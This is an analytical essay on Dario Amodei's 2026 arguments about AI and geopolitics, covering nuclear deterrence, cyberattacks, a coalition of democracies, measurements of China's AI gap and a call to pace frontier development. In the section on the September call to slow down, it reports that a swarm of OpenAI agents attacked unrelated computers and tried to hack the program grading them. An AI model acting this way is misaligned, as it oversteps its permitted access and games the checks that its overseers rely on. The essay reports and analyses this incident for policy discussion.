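This worry does not depend on a breakthrough against submarines or satellites, but it is weakest when a country faces conquest. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Luisa Rodriguez that contests between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on which side cares more and will run greater risks. A country cares most about its territory and the survival of its government, so its nuclear threat is most believable when those are at stake. An attacker would find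 it safer to defy the threat over something smaller, such as a disputed island or a distant ally.

Amodei also fears that countries might judge the deterrent differently, which could destabilise it. He told Patel, for example, that if two sides each believe they have a 90 percent chance of winning, they can't both be right, but a fight is much more likely.

For example, suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 30 in a war, whoever won. If each puts its own chance of winning at 50 percent, it expects a net gain of 20 from fighting and would rather split the prize and get 50. If each puts its chance at 90 percent, it expects a net gain of 60 and would rather fight.

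The damage from a nuclear war would normally far outweigh anything the attacker could win, so optimism about the fighting isn't enough to start one. The attacker must also believe that its AI has neutralised the other side's weapons, while the other side believes its own weapons still work and refuses to give way. This could happen even if the AI had no effect on the weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly proposes that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk countries will take in adding AI to their nuclear systems.

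### How likely deterrence is to fail

Others had asked the question before Amodei. Goldstein and Salib asked in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) whether AGI would break the deterrence that has kept the superpowers from total war. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed it at length in November 2025 on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

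Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive. They told Rodriguez that AI may well make nuclear weapons easier to find, but that an attacker would need to be nearly certain of eliminating them all. The attacker could not rehearse against the real target, and a president might not trust an AI system's assurance that nothing had been missed. Even a 95 percent effective strike would not end deterrence.

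They also disagree with Amodei about what the weaker side could do. He replies to the objection that countries could answer drones with drones and cyberattacks with better cyberdefence by arguing that these defences will work only with comparably powerful AI. The outcome then depends on the balance of AI power, which a self-reinforcing lead could upset. But Winter-Levy argues that many ways of protecting nuclear forces don't require equivalent technology. A country with weaker AI can use simple measures to make an attacker less certain, which may be enough to deter it. Amodei's claim is more plausible for a battle between drone swarms, where the defender has to match the attacker's numbers and quality.

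Their main exception is very rapid AI progress. If one country's AI improved faster than its rivals could adapt their forces, the rivals could face what Winter-Levy calls windows of vulnerability. They could see a huge new missile defence system and respond to it, but they might not notice that an intelligence agency had become much better at analysing data it already had. Winter-Levy still expects physics and slow bureaucracies to hold the attacker back. Pimpale (2026) is more worried, and argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction.

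Amodei's claim is defensible if it is only that nobody can be confident nuclear deterrence would hold. Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't claim certainty either, and they also want governments to prepare. But their reasons for doubting that AI could remove a deterrent are more detailed than anything in his essay. Those reasons make it hard to expect that an AI lead would defeat deterrence, particularly a lead of only a year or two.

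### The most powerful AI and cyberattacks

Amodei makes two claims about cyberattacks that seem to conflict. In the part of the essay on terrorism, he says he worries less about cyberattacks than about biological weapons, because cyberattacks are less likely to kill people and because, if people invest in defence, there is at least some hope that it can keep up with attack or even outpace it. In the part on seizing power, he says sufficiently powerful AI could probably compromise any computer system in the world.

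He addresses this in a footnote. Even if the technology favours neither attack nor defence, he fears that nobody will be able to defend against the country with the most powerful AI. On this view, defence can keep up when both sides have equally good AI, but not when the attacker's is better.

An invented example shows when that would be true. Suppose we grade the flaws in a bank's software from 1 to 10 by how hard they are to find, and the bank's AI finds and fixes everything up to grade 7. An attacker with equally good AI finds nothing. An attacker whose AI can find flaws up to grade 8 can get in only if the software has a grade 8 flaw. The bank can also inspect its code before any attacker sees it, and take its most important machines offline.

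So Amodei's two claims are consistent, but his footnote doesn't show that the leader could compromise any system. Taken literally, the footnote would mean that a country with a one-week lead in AI could break into every computer on Earth. The result must depend on the size of the lead and the number of flaws that only the leader's AI can find, and he estimates neither. He was more careful with Patel, saying that a country might gain offensive cyber dominance "unless the other side has an equivalent defense". Keeping a machine offline could be part of such a defence, even for a country with weaker AI.

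The question matters for deterrence because the attack on launch-detection satellites would be a cyberattack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told Rodriguez that a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to prevent a nuclear response, because leaders depend on digital networks to reach their forces. But governments have strong reasons to protect those networks much better than banks protect their software. If Amodei's footnote were true without exception, America's allies would also be unable to defend themselves against American AI.

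### Outclassing, containing and weakening autocracies

Above all, Amodei wants democracies to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and datacenters to the CCP. He compares defending such sales as a way to help America "win" to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Delaying China by a few years would also give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

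In a footnote, he says he would oppose chip sales even if powerful AI were much further off. He argues that China will develop its own chips whatever America does, so sales would only help it in the meantime. This goes further than his argument to ChinaTalk a year earlier, which depended on powerful AI arriving before China could catch up. The new argument assumes that export controls do little to speed up China's chip industry, which critics of the controls dispute.

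He also wants democracies to arm themselves with AI, and says this is why Anthropic supplies intelligence and defence agencies in the United States and allied democracies. His priorities include defending Ukraine and Taiwan and helping intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He argues that democracies can ultimately answer threats from autocracies only if they "match and outclass them militarily". He thinks a coalition dominant in AI could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression.

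Amodei wants to limit repression as well as prevent conquest, because a balance of power would not protect people living under autocracies. Several countries with powerful AI might be unable to conquer one another, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, yet each could still repress its own population. But a government whose enemies were trying to weaken it from inside would have a strong reason to build AI faster and to distrust any agreement they offered.

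Amodei also describes a stronger position, that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. He writes that AI might leave democracy as the only viable form of government, just as industrialisation made feudalism unworkable. Patel took this to mean that the CCP could not continue to exist. Amodei answered that he had been exploring the view and wasn't necessarily endorsing it. He said that if democracies committed to overthrowing every authoritarian government, those governments would act now in ways that could cause instability. Patel also pointed out that a new technology could make democracy obsolete instead, and Amodei agreed that it "could go either way".

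Amodei told Patel that he wanted democracies to have a "strong hand" in negotiating the rules for a world with AI, but that complete control would be wrong. He suggested that democracies might sell cures for diseases to authoritarian countries but not datacenters. They might also look for ways to give people in those countries their own AI to protect them from surveillance. He admitted that this might cause authoritarian governments to disintegrate from within.

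### The limits at home

Amodei would let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate.

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches in the United States, but Amodei thinks the government could use AI to get around it. It would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in a public place. Until now, officials could not have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe and connect them, and work out the political loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment to prevent this.

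He finds it harder to set limits on autonomous weapons and strategic advice, because democracies may need both. He most fears that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". Human soldiers can refuse to fire on protesters, but a handful of people might operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests closer oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive, and warns against rushing autonomous weapons into use.

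Once democracies have set these limits for themselves, Amodei wants them to build an international taboo. He would treat some large-scale AI surveillance and propaganda, and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, as crimes against humanity.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* argues that Amodei considers the same tools legitimate against autocracies abroad. This is partly right, since he wants intelligence services to weaken autocracies from inside and his formula sets no clear limit on spying on foreigners. But his proposed taboo would also restrict democracies, and he never endorses brainwashing a foreign population.

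The Decoder also notes that Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and that its partner Palantir supplies software American immigration authorities use to track down migrants. These ties don't necessarily break Amodei's rules, but a supplier can't easily control what a government does with a general-purpose tool.

The government tested the limits within weeks. Ma (2026) reported on 28 February that Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic and accused it of endangering troops. The dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei called the company patriotic but kept to his "red lines". Fortune reported that in March a judge asked Anthropic and the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) to explain the government's treatment of the company as a supply-chain risk. Amodei had shown that he would keep his limits even when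 doing so harmed the company. But the government could still buy AI from a company without such limits, so they would bind the government only if they were law.

Thezvi thinks the threat to democracy is more basic than particular abuses such as surveillance. Governments have needed their people as workers, soldiers and officials, which has given citizens leverage. With powerful AI, governments might no longer need them, and restricting surveillance would not restore that leverage. Laws restricting surveillance may still be worth passing early, while citizens have enough power to insist on them.

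### Is an autocracy a threat to other countries?

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that Amodei confuses autocratic government with aggression. Amodei himself says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI, but repression at home doesn't show that a government will attack anyone else. The magazine considers the United States far more aggressive than China, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland. Thezvi, who supports chip controls, likewise thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

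The best reply is that a country's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do with overwhelming power. A government that has been cautious because war was dangerous might be less cautious if AI made victory easy. Current Affairs also makes its case without discussing Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. And American voters can remove an aggressive president, a power Chinese citizens don't have over the CCP.

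This reply supports preventing a Chinese monopoly on powerful AI, but it doesn't show that an American one would be safe. If overwhelming power makes governments more aggressive, it could do the same to Washington. Elections help only if they keep working, and Amodei ranks democracies second among those who might misuse AI. He told Patel that he would prefer a coalition to a single leading country, although a coalition would take more international cooperation than governments currently seem to want.

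Current Affairs also accuses him of overlooking the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which arms itself in response. The magazine says the word "entente" recalls the alliances before the First World War, which drew one country after another into a local conflict. It argues that the United States should work with China through international institutions, and notes that Amodei never mentions the United Nations.

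Amodei doesn't believe that authoritarian states would stop developing AI, since it is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but sees some chance of it against biological weapons, because dictators don't want bioterrorism either. Doubts about enforcement are a good reason not to rely on a promise from Beijing, but they don't resolve the security dilemma, which is most dangerous when countries can't trust one another's promises. Amodei recognises that differing views of the nuclear balance could lead to war, but he doesn't consider whether a coalition set on outclassing China would make such a misjudgement more likely.

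## The June 2026 proposal for a coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed how democracies should organise themselves for powerful AI five months after he questioned whether nuclear deterrence would survive it. The proposal takes up the last of five policy chapters in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

He begins by rejecting the habit of treating AI as an industry like the internet or telecommunications, in which America wins by getting other countries to use its products. OpenAI had argued for a similar approach in March 2025, and the Trump administration's Action Plan partly adopted it. Amodei believes AI will reset the "whole game board" of geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did.

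His reason is the amount of thinking AI could do for a country. He imagines 100 million AI "geniuses", twice the number in his January essay, and assigns groups of ten million to tasks such as weapons research or intelligence. Each group would outnumber the roughly nine million full-time researchers that UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018. On this basis, he likens the advantage over a country that has no powerful AI, or is three years behind, to that of Marines over medieval swordsmen.

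The nuclear comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. America's monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, longer than the lead in his example, yet it gave the country little leverage over the Soviet Union. One reason is that America knew how to make bombs but had few of them, about nine in mid-1946.

### Six goals

Amodei wants democracies to form a global coalition that would grow much as the entente would have, until ideally the whole world has joined. He gives it six goals:

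1. Members share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. He calls two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step.
2. They coordinate their rules on AI's dangers, so that companies face compatible standards, and their police and intelligence services jointly pursue terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI.
3. They share AI's benefits, for example by aligning their approval of new medicines.
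4. They defend one another, both with AI and against their adversaries' AI.
5. They reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.
6. They help one another to stabilise their economies, because mass job losses in one country can spread to others.

For mutual defence, he wants the coalition to produce enough drones and cyberdefences, build secret datacenters and AI-run factories, and share intelligence. He doesn't say whether an attack on one member would oblige the others to fight, as it does in NATO. He also doesn't say whether allies would receive America's best models or only the drones and warnings those models help to produce.

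The fifth goal would be hard even for the United States to meet. Amodei's safeguards include giving a court or legal panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, banning those weapons at home, and stopping the government from buying Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis, which he notes current law allows. The United States would therefore fall short of the goal until Congress changed the law. Amodei says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he does not say who would judge whether a member had kept its promises.

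### The rules that members would share

The second goal is to spread abroad the rules that Anthropic first wants in America. Alongside the essay, Amodei released the company's Advanced AI Framework, which proposes a law on frontier models. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in these four areas, and the law would guard against political favouritism. The testers could be a government agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

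In March 2025 Anthropic wanted compulsory tests only if the evidence of risk warranted them, and Amodei argues that it now does. He thinks a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary policy, where he says requirements of little value can easily take up 95 percent of compliance work. The company therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now wants binding rules and accepts that stricter ones may follow if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than airliners. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, called the case for a government veto important.

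Such a law would help protect the lead by making theft harder, but it could also shrink the lead by delaying the release of models that fail a test. However, the power Amodei describes covers only deployment, so a company could presumably keep using a blocked model internally, including to build the next one. A veto might therefore do little to reduce the country's lead, even if the company lost customers.

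### What changed since 2024

The entente Amodei proposed in October 2024 would have used military superiority to put pressure on other countries. His 2026 proposal relies mainly on exclusion, as countries outside the coalition would get no chips, shared medicines or protection. He now writes of mutual defence rather than superiority, but the swordsmen comparison describes a more lopsided contest than anything in the earlier essay. Officials in Beijing would probably pay more attention to that comparison than to the word "defence".

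He also changed the conditions for joining. Countries in the entente would have supported a strategy to promote democracy, whereas the coalition would begin with democracies and then admit less like-minded countries that met its standards. A monarchy that gave up AI surveillance might qualify, but the Chinese Communist Party could hardly do so without changing how it rules.

In 2024 Amodei hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually stop competing. He now accepts that some may never join the coalition, and wants it to "contain and outcompete" them. Containment can take decades; America contained the Soviet Union for about four. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chip-making within 10 to 15 years. If it does, chip controls alone couldn't support containment for as long as four decades.

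The testing rules partly answer Tegmark's complaint that the entente assumed people could control the AI they were racing to build. The coalition would look for signs of losing control, but this helps only if members are willing to accept delays when they find such signs.

Amodei thanks Jason Matheny and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for comments on drafts. Both co-wrote the December 2024 paper on "democratic advantage" in AI, so the coalition proposal is linked to the same circle of people as the entente, though commenting on a draft doesn't imply endorsing it.

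The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objects that Amodei understands cooperation mainly as like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. He does leave the coalition open to all countries, but none of its six goals involves negotiating with those that stay outside, even though he told Patel in February that he wanted democracies to be in a strong position in such negotiations.

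### How far behind is China?

No published measurement puts China close to three years behind. The most widely cited figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in the first five months of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested two Chinese open-weight models. Epoch AI and CAISI, the American government's testing body, have also compared China and the United States directly.

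| Measured by | Models compared | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American, general ability | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

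Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. It takes each day's best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the record-holder was not clearly better. If the best open-weight model on 1 May can't be told apart from the record-holder of 1 January, the gap is four months. This method favors open-weight models, and Epoch says a stricter rule would make the gap six months. The figure may still be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

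The gap also isn't one between countries, because Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models and some of Alibaba's models are closed. The direct comparison is better for Amodei's purposes, but its data end in December 2025.

The British institute tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from those suited to a data analyst to those that take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as American models four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one five months older. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyberattacks even when it came out, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was more than seven months, despite the headline range.

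UK AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the Chinese models had been catching up. But the two models had caught up only with American models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances. In July the two governments tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on one test of turning software flaws into attacks, while the leading American models scored 76 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the result compares what the models can do rather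 than what the public can do with them.

CAISI based its estimate that V4 Pro lags by eight months partly on tests that developers can't see in advance. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, then eight months old. The choice of test explains much of the difference. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99, but on a private programming test they scored 44 and 78. Across all the tests, CAISI's scale implies that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

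*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. Correcting for this would raise Epoch's estimate of four months to roughly CAISI's eight. The post also warns that people often run open models through outside suppliers, whose versions may be worse than the original. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and cites another index, in which the gap has held steady rather than widened.

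More recent estimates also vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber skills. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a forecast that the gap might grow to nine months as Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips and American companies made distillation harder. Yet in October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had shrunk to 3 percent from 15 percent earlier in the year. That estimate measures the gap in points rather than months, comparing a DeepSeek score of 81.1 with 83.4 for an Anthropic model. As the mathematics competition shows, models that score within a few points of each other near the top of an easy test can differ widely on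 a harder one.

Even nine months is only a quarter of the three years Amodei imagines. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158 three years later, a rise of 32 points. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points, a quarter of that rise. For an eight-month gap to contain three years of progress at today's pace, AI would have to improve four and a half times as fast. A self-reinforcing lead might eventually produce that speedup, but it is far more than the near-doubling that METR found.

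None of these measurements captures a military lead, because they cover models that companies have released, not the systems that armies use. They also don't measure how many copies of a model each country could run. If China had an eleventh of America's computing power, it could run only about nine million geniuses while America ran 100 million. That disadvantage may matter more than the delay, and it supports Amodei's emphasis on chips. Cheaper models could offset some of it. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

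In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and getting no clear answer. Amodei specifies three years, but he doesn't explain why he chose that figure or how useful an eight-month lead would be.

### From many minds to military power

Marines would defeat medieval swordsmen because they have rifles, artillery, aircraft and ammunition. These come from an industrial economy, and a medieval king could not have made them even with the blueprints. Powerful AI would similarly supply designs, but not the industry needed to build them.

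In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei himself explained why more intelligence isn't always more power. An air force needs both planes and pilots, he wrote, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much when it is out of planes. Other things can likewise limit what intelligence achieves. Cells grow and machines move only so fast, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. Data may be scarce, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits delay inventions that already work. He expected these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but thought it would later find ways around many of them. He guessed that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace.

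Weapons development faces similar limits. Suppose a new drone needs ten rounds of testing, and each round takes three weeks because engineers have to build a prototype, fly it and study what failed. Ten million geniuses may not shorten each round by much, but they could choose better designs and need only four rounds. Development time would fall from 30 weeks to 12. An eight-month lead could then mean being almost three generations of drones ahead instead of one, provided the country's factories could switch to each new design in time.

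Larger weapons would take longer. The F-35 fighter entered American service in 2015, nearly 14 years after the government chose its maker. Even at ten times the speed, that process would take more than 16 months, about twice the gap that CAISI measured.

Factory capacity can limit production even when nothing new has to be invented. The 155-millimetre artillery shell is an old design, yet America took more than two years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine to raise production from about 14,000 a month to about 40,000, because it was short of machines, explosives and production lines. AI could help plan new factories and run their robots, but somebody would still have to build the factories, and China starts with far more manufacturing capacity. Amodei recognises this in his goals for mutual defence, which include enough production as well as research.

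Testing and approval also take time. Amodei notes that a new medicine typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and warns that AI will overload the system unless regulators accept simulations in place of some experiments. Armed forces could also use more simulations, but they have little data on how an enemy would respond to a weapon it has never faced. They might skip some tests in an emergency, at the risk of fielding weapons that fail.

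Soldiers then have to learn to use what they receive. In 1940 France's tanks were at least as good as Germany's, but the Germans had put radios in theirs and trained the crews to fight together, and France fell in six weeks. A country with slightly weaker AI could gain a similar advantage by adopting it faster.

Because of these limits, a lead of a few months is unlikely to produce sudden, general superiority on the battlefield. The limits matter least in cyberwar, where the weapons are software and don't have to be built in factories.

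### Mythos Preview as evidence

Amodei's best evidence also concerns cyberwar. He writes that Claude Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of strategic importance to nations. He says that he and others struggled for years to convince most policymakers to prepare, because people who looked only at what AI could already do saw something like a new consumer app. Mythos Preview made the danger visible to them because its hacking abilities threatened banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He expects biological risks to follow soon.

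The British institute's tests support part of this. Edge Briefing AI's *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously* reports that no model could complete any of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks in April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them a year later. The institute also tested the model on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Edge Briefing AI describes the model as able to complete such an attack on its own.

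A country one year behind would therefore have lacked a skill that the leader's model mostly had. In this field, at least, Amodei's point holds even if the gap is shorter than three years.

But the simulated network is much easier to attack than a defended one. UK AISI says its simulations start with the attacker already inside the network and have no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. A live defender could notice the attacker at any step and disconnect the machine. If the chance of discovery at each step were only 3 percent, an attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed about 38 percent of the time.

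Military systems add further obstacles. Many have no connection to the internet, and some run unusual software that an attacker can't obtain and practise on. An attacker in a war would also have to disable a radar or a missile battery at a chosen hour and keep it disabled, whereas the test measures how many steps the model completes. Mythos Preview is good evidence that AI can help a state to spy and to disrupt poorly defended companies, but weak evidence that AI could disable another country's armed forces.

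The skills also spread. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw because the fix shows where to look. Still, a Chinese model half a year behind could threaten people with fully updated browsers, so the comparison to swordsmen facing Marines fits poorly here.

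UK AISI sees the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Browser makers can issue many updates in four to seven months, but armed forces often take years to replace the software in their ships and aircraft.

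## The September 2026 call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Eight months earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called stopping the technology, or "even substantially slowing" it, "fundamentally untenable".

In January he had argued that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself once someone has enough data and computing power. He expected authoritarian countries to carry on even if every company in the democracies slowed down together.

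By July Amodei had moved part of the way toward calling for a slowdown. He signed an open letter, organised by employees of frontier AI companies, that called for the means to pace AI development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the letter and cited its own research on AI that builds AI. In September Amodei went beyond asking for the ability to slow development and called for a slowdown.

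### What changed over the summer

The first of Amodei's two reasons is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. The evidence for this was mixed, since Anthropic's own measures in September were less striking than METR's later ones.

His second reason is a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed some agents for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

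He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or mount a cyberattack, so studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do have these faults. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he would spend the time on running AI companies more carefully, testing models, and learning what happens inside them.

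By the same logic, a year spent studying the models of 2028 might be more useful than a year spent studying those of 2026. A country with only a few months to spare might therefore do better to save some of them for later. Amodei's main reason not to wait is his forecast about the botnet.

### The three steps

Pacing, as Amodei defines it, doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

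1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks already work alongside embedded government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress.
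3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The first step would let companies see whether their competitors were keeping a promise to slow down, though it doesn't slow anything by itself. The second conflicts with competition law, which generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He wants companies to begin setting standards voluntarily while lawmakers work. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, especially on a plan from the company that is currently winning.

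Companies would also have to agree on what to limit. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". thezvi's *AI #196* reported a partial answer from OpenAI, which in November published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed that other companies do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI's figures cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, so a company could report slow progress there while improving its models quickly through reinforcement learning.

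### A lead as a buffer

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei agrees with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He expects the Chinese projects to take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If those risks did not materialize, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" to give democracies "breathing room" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

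He had made the same argument to ChinaTalk in early 2025, when he said that two evenly matched rivals have the least room to slow down, because either side would fall behind by taking a month to fix a fault. By January 2026 he was using the word "buffer" for the time that chip restrictions would gain, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) reported. Anthropic added in its May paper on 2028 that a lead would help in safety talks with Chinese experts.

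This argument might reconcile his two statements. In January he rejected a slowdown that left authoritarian countries free to overtake democracies, and in September he proposed one that stays within the democracies' lead. The argument also gives people who distrust talk of military dominance a reason to want a lead.

But any time democracies use for caution shortens their lead. If America led by 18 months and used 12 of them for caution, its military advantage would shrink to six months. A coalition that wants both careful development and the "robust military superiority" described in Amodei's 2024 essay therefore needs a longer lead than either goal would require alone.

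### How much caution a lead can buy

Most published estimates put China four to eight months behind, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

If a company with a four-month lead pauses for a year while its rival continues at the usual speed, it ends up eight months behind. A four-month pause would leave the two level. If both paused for a year, the leader would still be four months ahead. Working at two-thirds of its usual speed for a year would have the same effect as a four-month pause, because the leader would make eight months' progress while the rival made 12.

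Now suppose that critical capabilities are 24 months away at full speed, and the leader takes 36 months to reach them, which gives it an extra year. A rival that starts four months behind will draw level if it makes 28 months' progress in that time. To stay in front, the leader needs the rival to work at less than 28/36, or 78 percent, of its usual speed. The same calculation gives these limits for other cases:

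| Extra time the leader takes | Rival's speed limit, four-month lead | Rival's speed limit, eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 78 percent | 89 percent |
| Two years | 58 percent | 67 percent |

China's current pace already reflects existing export controls, so new measures would have to slow China further, not just preserve today's gap. This is why Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with demands for tighter limits on chips and chip-making machines, better protection against model theft, and penalties for unauthorised distillation.

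An American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that if American companies coordinated, they might therefore slow the frontier and still keep their lead. If Chinese companies owed half their progress to public American models, and lost that half during a year-long American pause, they would finish the year two months ahead of American companies instead of eight. mtslive calls the argument speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American models.

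It also notes that companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would help keep the lead but do little about accidents inside the companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents in one of OpenAI's own tests.

Amodei's plan also weakens one of his earlier reasons for expecting a lead to last, that it might reinforce itself. He now wants to restrain AI that builds better AI, and in November he called for legal speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". If only democracies obeyed such limits, they would give up this way of extending their lead, while China could still use it.

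### Getting China to slow down as well

If both sides slow down, the leader keeps its lead, however long the slowdown lasts. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which he considers unlikely. One level in between is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on SALT, the arms-control talks in which America and the Soviet Union capped their missiles.

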